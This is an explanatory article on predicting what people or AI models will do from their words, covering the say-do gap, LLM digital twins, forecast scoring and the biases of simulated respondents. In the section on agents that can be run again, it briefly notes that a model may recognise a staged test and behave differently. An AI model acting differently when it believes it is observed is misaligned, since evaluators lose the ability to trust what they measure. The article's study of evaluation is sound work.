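# Predicting what a person or an AI model will do from what it has said

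## What forecasting actions from words involves

Forecasting actions from words means using a record of what an agent has said, answered or chosen to predict a particular later answer or deed, called the target action. The agent may be a person or an AI model. Intelligence analysts have made such forecasts about foreign leaders since the Second World War, and social scientists make them about survey respondents. More recently, researchers have used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for much of the predicting. The companies that develop these models also want forecasts of how the models themselves will behave.

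Suppose a woman works in the accounts department of a large company. In a long interview about her life and opinions, she says she would report a colleague she caught committing fraud. A researcher gives the transcript to a language model and asks what she would do, and the model predicts that she would report him. A year later, she finds invoices that a colleague has falsified. The prediction is correct if she reports him.

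The forecast can go wrong in the record, the simulation or the action. The record may not show the clerk's dispositions, because she wanted to impress the interviewer or had never thought about the matter before being asked. The simulation may misread the record, for instance by answering as a typical accounts clerk would and ignoring what was peculiar to her. And her action may differ from anything she would have said. Even a model that copied her answers perfectly would predict a report, since that is what she would sincerely say. It would be wrong if she then thought of her manager's friendship with the culprit and put the invoices back in the drawer. The difference between what an agent says it would do and what it does is called the say-do gap.

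*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) provides some evidence on the size of that gap for fraud. Oelrich asked 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia whether they had ever suspected a serious economic crime at their current company. Almost one in five had, and he asked them whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 to 5. He scored a real report as 5 and real silence as 1. The mean was 2.70 among the 233 people who had faced the decision and 3.35 among the 935 who imagined it. A mean of 2.70 implies that a little over 42% of the first group had reported.

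Fear of retaliation also seemed to matter more in real cases. Each extra point of fear, on a five-point scale, went with a drop of 0.32 in the reporting score among people who had faced the decision and 0.08 among those who imagined it. This result is less secure than the difference in means. When Oelrich kept only the firmest hypothetical answers and used a different regression, the two effects no longer differed significantly. He also compared different people, and none of the 233 had told him beforehand what they would do, so the study doesn't test forecasts about individuals. Their accounts of what they did are also survey answers. If some of them remembered themselves as braver than they were, the true gap is wider.

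Better data are scarce. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples and found that the characteristics associated with intending to report wrongdoing differ from those associated with actually reporting it. They located only two studies that linked intention to reporting.

### Innkeepers and foreign leaders

In the best-known demonstration of the problem, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled widely in the United States with a young Chinese couple between 1930 and 1932, when prejudice against Asians was common and open. They stopped at 251 hotels, auto-camps, restaurants and cafés, and only one turned them away. Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to the establishments to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not. In his 1934 paper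 on the study, he wrote that attitudes as researchers usually measured them were "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation" (quoted in Sechrest, 2010, *Not all attitudes are created equal*).

The comparison is loose. About half of the establishments never answered, the person who opened the letter may not have been the one at the desk, and the letter asked about a whole category of people, whereas the desk clerk had met two particular travellers in LaPiere's company. The visits also came before the letters, so nobody was forecasting anything. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that most readers have misunderstood the result. On their reading, a true attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, and LaPiere found a discrepancy between that tendency and whatever a questionnaire measures. If so, the failure was in the record, because the innkeepers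 acted in character and the letters were poor evidence of that character.

Governments faced a harder problem, because the people whose actions they wanted to predict would not fill in questionnaires. George (1955), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, examined the work of wartime analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission, who tried to infer the Nazi leadership's policy calculations from German radio and press. The study of leaders at a distance became a small discipline during the Cold War. Leites (1951), in *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, a study for the RAND Corporation, introduced operational code analysis, which is still one of the discipline's most widely used methods. An operational code is a leader's set of beliefs about what the political world is like and how to act in it, and the analyst reconstructs it from the leader's own words.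 Content analysts have since applied the method to more than a million words spoken by Vladimir Putin. Other analysts took a more clinical approach. Dekleva (2021), in *The past, present and future of leadership analysis*, traces the classified psychological profiles that Walter Langer and Jerrold Post wrote for American policymakers.

All of this assumes that public speech reveals belief, but leaders have strong reasons to say in public what serves them. Dyson and Raleigh addressed this objection in *Public and private beliefs of political leaders* by comparing Saddam Hussein's public rhetoric with what he said in private. Even a perfect match between the two would settle only the record step, because a leader who believes what he says in public may still back down.

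The tradition now includes language models. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the CIA spent two years developing a tool that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. *Intelligence Advantage*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews the CIA's briefings on African leaders between 1961 and 1987. It credits the agency's human analysts with real success but calls the AI models available when it was written "underwhelming" for the purpose.

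### How a language model answers as someone else

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a text x₁, x₂, …, xₜ and returns a probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training. They have the model predict each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it, and after each batch of predictions they adjust the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model writes an answer by drawing one token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Further training on examples of good replies turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

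The simplest way to make a model answer as a particular person is to put that person's record into the prompt, the text that a user supplies. In Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), the researchers insert the full transcript of an interview, instruct the model to imitate the person interviewed, and add the question. The model itself does not change, but the probabilities of its answers depend on the transcript, so a passage about, say, a strict religious upbringing makes some answers more probable and others less. A language model that has one real person's record and the instruction to answer as that person is called a digital twin.

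Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes a model's weights by training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case people's records paired with their answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried both methods on 1,052 American adults. Each had sat for an interview of about two hours and then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinions and circumstances. With a person's interview and other survey answers in its prompt, the freely downloadable model Qwen3.5-27B matched that person's answer 69.0% of the time. After fine-tuning on other participants, it matched 75.2% of the time.

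The fine-tuned model made that gain after learning from other people's answers to the same questions it was predicting. To do the same for the woman in the accounts department, a researcher would need interviews with many people who later discovered a fraud, and a record of what each of them did about it. A researcher without such data could fine-tune a model on a broad range of human responses and hope that the benefit carries over. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on individual responses to experiments. On studies absent from its training, its spread of answers matched the human spread 26% better than that of the model it started from.

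The same method produced Centaur from people's responses in cognitive experiments. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) lists the two together.

Park and colleagues' best result without fine-tuning came from a stronger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which matched 72.8% of the survey answers when its prompt included both the interview and the survey. Guessing the most common answer every time would have matched 59.3%, and participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. These are good scores, but they compare predicted answers with actual answers, so they test only the simulation step and not the other two. If the survey had asked about reporting a colleague's fraud, predicting the woman's "yes" would have counted as correct regardless of what she did when she found the invoices.

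### From attitude to deed

Besides what she said in the interview, a researcher could have collected other things from her, some of them more closely tied to what she would do. An attitude is the furthest from action. It is a tendency to favour or disfavour something: she thinks fraud is wrong and admires people who expose it. An intention is closer, since it is a plan for her own conduct. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, on which Oelrich relies, derives intention from a person's attitude to the act, the pressure she perceives from others, and how easy or difficult she expects the act to be. According to the theory, intention and behaviour differ only when the act's real difficulty differs from what she expected, which is why Oelrich looked to factors such as retaliation to explain the gap.

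A hypothetical choice is more specific than an intention. The researcher describes a situation, such as one involving a sum of money, a colleague and a manager, and the participant chooses what she would do. Whistleblowing researchers mostly measure intention with such scenarios, so they tend not to distinguish the two. In an incentivised choice, the participant gains or loses money, or faces some other consequence, depending on her answer. For example, an experimenter might let her see another participant cheat, then charge her part of her earnings to report it. Field behaviour is what she does in ordinary life, with her job and friendships at stake.

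Economists divide this sequence mainly at the point where choices begin to have consequences. A stated preference is what people say they prefer or would do when their answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is what their actual choices show they prefer. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, when he proposed inferring preferences from purchases alone. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A, and she is inconsistent if she buys B on another day when she could still afford A. The inference holds only for the options as the chooser saw them. An employee who keeps quiet about a fraud reveals that she preferred silence to reporting it, given what she expected to suffer for reporting, but she may still sincerely hate fraud.

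Information that helps predict people's answers does not always help predict choices with real consequences, even when the stakes are small. Park and colleagues also had their participants play five economic games for real money, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another. Adding interviews and surveys to the prompt had greatly improved predictions of survey answers, but it did not improve predictions of choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, these predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for a model that had only a person's demographic details and 0.28 for a forecaster who predicted the group's average for everybody. Perhaps two hours of talk about one's life contain little about how one divides money with a stranger. Or the model may have misread the information it had, since its simulated players chose closer to the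 earnings-maximising option than the real ones did.

A choice with real money at stake isn't always a better guide to what someone will do than a conversation. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what an employee will do about falsified invoices. A dictator game, in which she decides how much money to share with another player, has real consequences but tests something very different. A detailed conversation about how she handled an earlier irregularity at work is much more relevant, even though nothing is at stake in it. Forecasters often have to choose between evidence that resembles the action in its stakes and evidence that resembles it in subject.

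### Agents that can be run again

A forecaster can observe a person in a given situation only once. If the woman finds the invoices and says nothing, the forecaster can't tell whether her silence was nearly certain or whether she might have spoken up on a different morning. Staging the situation again wouldn't settle this, because she would remember the first time. Even when people only repeat a questionnaire, they give a different answer about one time in five, as the two-week retest shows.

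An AI model is a file of weights that its developer can copy exactly. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model that keeps its books and has access to email would alert anyone to fraud. The company can place falsified invoices among the accounts, start a thousand copies from the same point, and count how many report the fraud. It can then change one detail, such as adding an instruction from the manager to leave the matter alone, and count again. The copies act differently because the model samples its tokens at random, so the count estimates the probability that the model will report the fraud. We cannot estimate that probability for a person, because a person cannot be copied.

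This removes the need for a separate simulation and for a record to build it from. The action step remains in a changed form, because the staged situation may differ from the real one in ways that matter, and the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly. Deployment simulation is one attempt to narrow that difference. Before releasing a new model, developers give it the openings of real past conversations and measure its replies. Developers can also ask the model what it would do if it found the invoices, and compare its answer with what the thousand copies did.

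## Choosing what to predict and how to score it

Before building a simulation, a forecaster has to decide exactly what it should predict. "If the woman in the accounts department finds a falsified invoice, she will tell the compliance office within a month" is a target action that someone can check. "What would she do about fraud?" is too vague, because people could argue afterwards about whether the forecast was right.

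A forecaster may not need to predict what any particular person will do. An employer deciding how many people should staff a reporting hotline only needs to know how many employees will call it, and errors about individuals don't matter if they cancel out. A forecast can be perfect for a group but useless for predicting any one person in it. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts every employee's answer to a question, and someone then shuffles the predictions randomly among the employees. The average and the spread stay the same, but many predictions are now matched to the wrong person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses this kind of shuffling to separate accuracy about groups from accuracy about individuals. It also reviews 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers. Of these, 35 tested only averages, and only six compared predictions with each participant's own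 answers to several questions.

Answers are much easier to collect than records of actions. A person asked what she would do about a falsified invoice may never come across one, and if she does, nobody may record what she did. Most published scores therefore measure how well a method predicts answers.

A forecaster who cares about unfamiliar situations also has to test the simulation on them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option that has been preselected for them. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one that the researchers designed, probably because the underlying model's training data included descriptions of the classic result.

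Finally, the target may be a single event or a rate. The woman will face the decision about the fraud only once, so if a forecaster gives a 70% chance that she will report it and she stays silent, her silence can't prove the forecast wrong. How often she queries irregular invoices over a year is easier to predict, because chance differences between days partly average out. When only single events are available, the forecaster has to collect many of them, from different people, and score the probabilities together.

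### Accuracy, error, correlation and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match what happened. For answers on a numerical scale, researchers often give credit for near misses. Peng and colleagues calculate

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale),

where the mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and answer, ignoring its direction. If a twin answers 6 and the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, the error is 1 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 0.833. This way of counting is generous. In Peng and colleagues' studies, answers drawn at random scored 0.629.

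Correlation across people measures whether the forecaster can tell people apart. For one question, it compares how the predictions vary from person to person with how the real answers vary. It is 1 when predictions and answers rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Two forecasters can be equally accurate even though their predictions correlate very differently with the outcomes. In an invented example, 90 of 100 employees say they would report a fraud and 10 say they would not. The first forecaster predicts "report" for everybody, so she is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the ten. Her correlation is strictly undefined because her predictions don't vary, though researchers usually count it as zero. The second forecaster predicts that twelve people would not report and is right about six of them. He is wrong about the other six and misses four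 of the ten, so he is also right 90% of the time, but his correlation is 0.49. Only his predictions would help an employer decide whom to encourage to report.

High correlation can also hide large errors. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Whether their twins answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, each answer is one point off, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly. Correlation ignores a constant shift like the one in the second pair, so it suits questions about who is more likely to act, but not how likely anyone is to act.

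Some studies instead calculate the correlation across questions, within one person's answers. A high correlation is much easier to get this way. Nearly everyone rates murder as worse than littering, so a forecaster who predicts the group's average answer to every question will match almost anyone's pattern of answers well without knowing anything about that person.

For forecasts stated as probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score:

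Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 that the woman will report costs 0.04 if she does and 0.64 if she doesn't. Lower is better, and saying 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, so exaggerated confidence doesn't pay.

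### Baselines and the skill score

These numbers mean little unless we know how a simple forecast would have scored. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for random draws from a large survey's distribution of scores. But two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts, so beating the random draws doesn't show that GPT-4 learned anything from the posts. GPT-4 was also much less accurate for people who were less open. Its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest openness and 0.2 for the quarter with the highest.

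A sensible baseline is the best forecast that uses nothing about the individual, usually the group's average or most common answer. Guesses drawn at random from the group's distribution are a weak baseline because their variation adds to the variation among people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average error of these guesses is about 41% larger than that of predicting the mean for everyone.

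The skill score puts a forecast on a scale between such a baseline and a benchmark that represents very good performance:

skill = (forecast − baseline) ÷ (benchmark − baseline).

In an invented example, the most common answer is right 60% of the time, a twin is right 70% of the time, and people repeat their own answers 80% of the time. The twin's skill is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5, so it covers half the distance between the baseline of 60% and people's own consistency of 80%. A forecast that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. The formula also works for errors, since both differences change sign.

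Many researchers instead divide the twin's accuracy by people's test-retest consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes this practice in the best-known twin studies. On the invented figures, the twin scores 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%, but guessing the most common answer would score 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The twin's score therefore includes everything a forecaster could have got right without a record.

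The same thing happens with real data. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions and later repeated some of them. Ahn and colleagues reported an accuracy of 72.65 for its twins and 81.63 for the participants' own retest, a ratio of 89%. Predicting the average answer of the other participants scored 75.56, a ratio of 93%, so the twins' skill score is −0.48.

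This baseline had an advantage because it used other people's answers to the very questions it was predicting, which the language model had not seen. A forecaster facing a new question would have no such answers, so a twin that loses to the group average may still be the best forecast available before anyone has asked the question. But the result still counts against the claim that the twin captures the individual, because a forecast containing no information about that person did better. To test that claim without the extra data, a researcher can run the same language model with the person's record removed and see how much worse its predictions get.

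The agreement expected by chance also depends on the question format. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) converts agreement into a skill score, with chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Agreement of 60% then scores 0.2 on a yes-or-no test and 0.5 on a test with five equally likely options.

### People's consistency as a benchmark

A perfect forecaster could predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them. Researchers often treat her consistency with herself as a ceiling, on the reasoning that no model can know her better than she knows herself. But suppose she answers yes to a certain question with probability 0.8, independently each time. Two of her answers match when both are yes or both are no, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A forecaster who always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so a skill score that uses her own consistency as the benchmark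 could exceed 1 on this question.

The same holds for correlations. Write each answer as y = s + e, where s is the person's stable view and e is noise that differs from one sitting to the next and is unrelated to s. The correlation between two sittings is then the stable share of the variance:

corr(y₁, y₂) = var(s) ÷ [var(s) + var(e)].

If two sittings correlate at 0.64, stable views account for 64% of the variance. A forecaster who knows s exactly would correlate with one sitting at √0.64 = 0.80, which is higher because only one side of the comparison contains noise. Researchers also use this square root as a noise ceiling in other fields, including brain imaging (*Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, 2026) and judgements of whether images look authentic (*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, 2026).

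A noise ceiling helps explain a poor result. Low correlations might mean that people answer inconsistently, in which case no better record or model would help. Ahn and colleagues checked this by subtracting each question's average from the answers in Twin-2K-500, leaving each person's deviations from the group. They estimated that 61.2% of the variance in these deviations was stable over about four weeks. The digital twins explained 5.28% of the variance, about 9% of the stable part, so most of the variance they missed was predictable in principle.

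The ceiling depends on the assumptions about noise used to estimate it. People look more stable than they are if they remember and repeat their first answers, and noisier if their views really change between sittings. The interval between sittings also matters. For 108 of 131 shared questions, Park and colleagues' participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than earlier reliability estimates from surveys two years apart. A benchmark measured over a week therefore doesn't suit a forecast about next year. Many actions have no retest, so forecasts of them can only be compared with perfect prediction, which makes the forecasts look further from their real limit than they are.

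### When simulated answers can replace real ones

Someone who only wants a group average might hope to survey fewer people and simulate the rest with LLM digital twins. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, call the extent to which this works "statistical substitutability". Twins can replace part of a sample if the smaller sample and the twins together estimate the human quantity without bias and at least as precisely as the full sample would.

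Prediction-powered inference never counts a simulated answer as a real one. Suppose a company surveys n employees and has simulated twins of those employees and of N others. It averages the twins' answers for the N others, then adds the average difference, real minus simulated, among the n it surveyed. If the twins are all too optimistic by the same amount, this correction removes the error. The method can also give the twins' answers less weight, down to zero, which limits the harm from poor predictions.

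This correction removes bias, but the gain in precision depends on the correlation across people, ρ. At best, the twins reduce the variance of the estimate by a share of

ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N),

which approaches ρ² when there are many more twins than surveyed people. A correlation of 0.5 could save up to a quarter of the variance, and a correlation of 0.1 could save 1%. To make up for a missing tenth of the sample, twins need a correlation above √0.10, or about 0.32.

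Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 and found no correlation above 0.26 between people and their digital twins. In 500 simulated attempts at each experiment, the twins never made up for a missing tenth of the original sample. One experiment tested how the wording of a choice affects what people choose. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 among people), but among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between person and twin was 0.003.

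These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, old model. Wang and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about hostility between American political parties, where knowing someone's party should help. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, even when they set the weight using the complete human sample. Twins this weak might still help a researcher try out a questionnaire, but would save very little of the cost of asking people.

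### Rare actions

Most actions that employers and governments worry about are uncommon, which makes high accuracy especially easy to achieve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of a company's 10,000 employees will falsify an invoice next year. A model reads their messages and flags 80% of those who will and 10% of those who won't.

It catches 80 of the 100 future culprits and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900 employees. Of its 1,070 alarms, 80 are right, or about 7.5%:

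P(fraud | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.075.

The model's accuracy is 89.9%. Predicting that nobody will falsify anything has an accuracy of 99%.

An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 7.5%. That might justify a second look at someone's invoices, but hardly an accusation. If the same share of culprits were caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for half the alarms to be right.

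A forecaster gets a better Brier score by treating the alarms as weak evidence. Ignoring the model and giving everyone a 1% chance scores 0.0099. Giving flagged employees 7.5% and the others 0.2% scores about 0.0094, which is about 5% better. Giving flagged employees 100% and the others 0% scores 0.101, about ten times worse than ignoring the model.

Test sets often hide this problem, because researchers include as many culprits as innocent people to have enough cases to study. On such a set, 89% of the same model's alarms would be right. Anyone using the model has to recalculate that figure with the base rate where it will run.

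### Checking someone else's claim

- Did the forecast concern individuals or averages, and answers or deeds?
- What did the best simple baseline score on the same cases, and what information did it use? None of the six individual-level papers in Ahn and colleagues' review compared its twins with each question's average answer.
- Did the researchers hold out the target questions, so that the simulation never saw the person's answers to them? Near-duplicates count as leakage too. Park and colleagues screened 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.
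- Could the model have learned the outcome in training? Famous experiments and past public events are poor tests unless the researchers can show that it hadn't.
- Did the researchers fix the forecasts and the scoring before they saw the outcomes? Peng and colleagues registered their 164 outcomes in advance. Park and colleagues registered their measures and core analyses, but added the combination of interview and survey, their most accurate simulation without fine-tuning, later.
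- If the action is rare, how many alarms would be false at its real base rate?

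## How simulated people differ from the people they copy

An accuracy score measures the size of a digital twin's errors but not their direction. Twins tend to err in the same few ways, so averaging over many people or questions doesn't remove the errors, as it would if they were random. A forecaster therefore has to know which errors to look for.

Peng and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Their 1,784 participants came from the Twin-2K-500 panel. The researchers gave OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters on circumstances, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and asked it the same new questions the person had answered. They also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information.

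| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation was 0.197, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them. The twins' group averages missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error a researcher would expect from asking only ten people.

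Almost all of these outcomes were things people said. Some were attitudes, such as how fair a surcharge seems, and others were intentions, such as how likely someone would be to share a news headline. Participants also made choices, for example between electricity plans, but Peng and colleagues classed the studies containing them as measuring behavioural intention. Participants did perform a few tasks, such as inventing ideas and answering knowledge questions. No category in the researchers' summary is specifically for choices with consequences for the participant, so the 0.197 measures how well twins predict answers, and there is no comparable figure for actions.

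### Twins that are too alike

The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues treat this variance compression as a sign of insufficient individuation, their first distortion. In an extreme case, almost 100% of the twins reported that high school was their father's highest level of education. The researchers attribute the distortion to the model starting from a default answer and adjusting it too little when it reads someone's record. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they were supposed to copy (0.252).

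Park and colleagues looked for the same problem in the November 2026 revision of their study, which used Claude Opus 5.5. They measured eight distortions in twins that had only demographics, then in twins that had the person's interview and survey answers as well. For each distortion they calculated

share of the gap closed = (demographic − rich) ÷ (demographic − human).

When the simulations used only demographics, the spread of their answers was 0.70 of the real spread. Using the richer record raised this to 0.87, which closed 57% of the gap. Of the eight distortions, the richer record closed 46% to 64% of the gap on seven and none of it on the eighth, hyper-rationality.

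Giving the model a person's full record also made the simulations more individual. Twins built from demographics alone agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic answerer, the same model with no personal information, 75% of the time. With the full record, agreement with the person rose to 73% and agreement with the generic answerer fell to 64%. When the people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

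Compression is a fault in a simulated population, but predictions about individuals should be somewhat compressed, because a forecaster who knows little about someone should guess near the average. Squared error is smallest when the spread of the predictions is r times the spread of the real answers, where r is the correlation between the two. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed Peng's twins and found that their spread was typically 0.63 times the human spread, and their correlation with the human answers was about 0.21. The twins therefore varied too little to represent the population, but still more than the best predictions of individuals would. If two twins are three points apart on a question, the best estimate is that the people they copy are about one point apart.

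### Stereotypes and tidy opinions

A twin can also differ from the default in the wrong way, by answering as a typical member of the person's group. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman rather than as the particular woman it copies. In Peng and colleagues' study of fees and surcharges, liberals supported regulation more than conservatives did, among both people and twins, but the liberals' twins supported it more strongly than the liberals themselves did. This stereotyping probably arises because a model was trained on a lot of text about what liberals think but has only one record of how a particular liberal differs.

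A forecaster can check whether a twin is relying on a demographic stereotype by building a second twin from demographics alone and comparing the full twin's answers with those of the second twin and the real person. Peng and colleagues' full twins were 0.132 away from their demographic versions, about half their distance from the real people. Park and colleagues' richest simulations agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic prediction. Twins built from a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 points.

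Stereotyping also makes a simulated person's opinions correlate too strongly. In real survey data, a person's opinion on one subject is a weak guide to her opinion on another. The average correlation between pairs of questions, ignoring its sign, was 0.12 for Park and colleagues' participants, 0.36 for demographic twins and 0.21 for twins with the full record. A single underlying dimension could explain 14% of the variation across all the participants' answers, compared with 43% for demographic twins and 24% for twins with the full record. If a twin of the woman in the accounts department is told that she is conservative, it may give typical conservative answers about business, religion and the police, and get wrong the subject on which she disagrees with other conservatives.

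Tests of a questionnaire's validity can easily miss the differences between simulated people and the people they copy. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, a scale of consumer minimalism predicted a preference for sparsely furnished apartments among simulated twins, as it did among people. Another study reproduced the known link between a word test of creativity and the quality of people's ideas. A simulation can reproduce such relationships across a group without matching any individual in it, and overly consistent opinions may make the relationships easier to reproduce.

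### Unequal accuracy and slanted answers

Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. The researchers call this representation bias, and suggest that the training text contains more from and about some groups than others. Any method that guesses near the middle will also be more accurate for moderate people, as Di Cursi and colleagues found with personality scores.

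Twins may also be less accurate for some groups only because people in those groups answer less consistently. To check for this, researchers can compare the accuracy of each group's twins with how consistently that group repeats its own answers on a retest. When Park and colleagues built twins from demographics alone, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between education groups. Using the full record reduced this gap to 2.7 points, less than the 3.5-point difference in the groups' own consistency. The gap between income groups also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

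Other errors shift everyone's answers in the same direction. The answers from Peng and colleagues' twins showed more acceptance of hiring algorithms than the participants' answers did, less concern that targeted advertising intrudes on privacy, more trust in other people, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. The researchers call these differences ideological biases. They could come from the training text, from later training on human ratings of answers, or from the developer's standing instructions to the model. The study did not separate these causes.

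A forecaster can detect such a slant by averaging the signed errors on each topic. Without a slant, overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel. If they don't, she can subtract the average error from later forecasts on the same topic. Park and colleagues averaged signed errors for political ideology and found almost no slant, whether the simulations used demographics or the full record. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a twin's answers can be neutral between left and right and still too favorable to technology.

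### Hyper-rationality

Simulated people also show too much knowledge and make too few mistakes. When Peng and colleagues asked about fees and surcharges in the marketplace, the twins' answers were much more accurate than the participants'. The prompt told the model to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases", but an instruction like this doesn't easily stop a language model from using what it has learned.

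Unlike the participants, the twins also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original. On the default effect, the participants tended to keep a preselected green electricity plan but not a preselected choice about organ donation, the textbook example. The twins did the reverse. Because a twin can copy a famous mistake from its training text, a test for hyper-rationality needs unfamiliar problems with a known best answer.

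Richer records did not make the simulated players less selfish in Park and colleagues' economic games. Their index of how far choices leaned towards maximising earnings was 0.013 for the participants, 0.042 for demographic twins and 0.043 for twins with the full record. Fine-tuning on other participants' choices didn't help either, because it made the simulated players contribute too much. The researchers suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

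For the woman who finds the falsified invoices, hyper-rationality and a second distortion could bias a forecast in opposite directions. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse on questions where one answer looks better to others, and they seemed to give the respectable answer more often than people did. That tendency would make a forecast too confident that she will report the fraud. If she could lose her job for reporting it, hyper-rationality would bias the forecast towards silence. Neither study tested which effect is stronger, so a forecaster can't tell in advance which way to correct.

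### Inflated effects in experiments

Researchers often want to know how people would react to a change, such as a new reporting policy, rather than what they would answer today. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both participants and twins. They compared the effects using Cohen's d, the mean difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation. The median effect was 8.2 times too large in demographic twins and 4.9 times too large in twins with the full record.

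The number of participants an experiment needs is proportional to 1/d², so a researcher who planned an experiment around an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. The twins did better at ranking the five experiments by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are very few to judge this by.

Variance compression is part of the reason, because a smaller standard deviation makes d larger. But if the spread in the experiments was similar to the 0.70 that Park and colleagues measured on survey questions, it would inflate d only about 1.4 times, so most of the excess must come from elsewhere. One of Peng and colleagues' studies suggests another source. Earlier research had found that people share fewer false headlines when prompted to think about accuracy. When Peng and colleagues tried this with entertainment news, it had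 no reliable effect on people, but the twins responded as the earlier research predicted.

Twins sometimes react too little, so dividing every simulated effect by five would not solve the problem. When Peng and colleagues asked participants to consider the other side of an argument, people changed their views more than twins did. Experience with people also doesn't help much in predicting these errors. The researchers asked 68 academics, managers and students to predict the effects of five experiments. The effect among people fell within the range of predictions in all five, but the effect among twins fell outside it in three.

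### Why richer records helped in one study and not the other

Peng and colleagues' twins resembled a generic answerer more than the person they copied, while Park and colleagues' richest twins resembled the person more. The amount of text can't explain this difference, because Peng's records were much longer than Park's interviews, which averaged about 6,500 words. Removing 80% of an interview also lowered the accuracy of Park's simulations by only 2.3 percentage points. At least three possible explanations remain, and the studies test them only in part.

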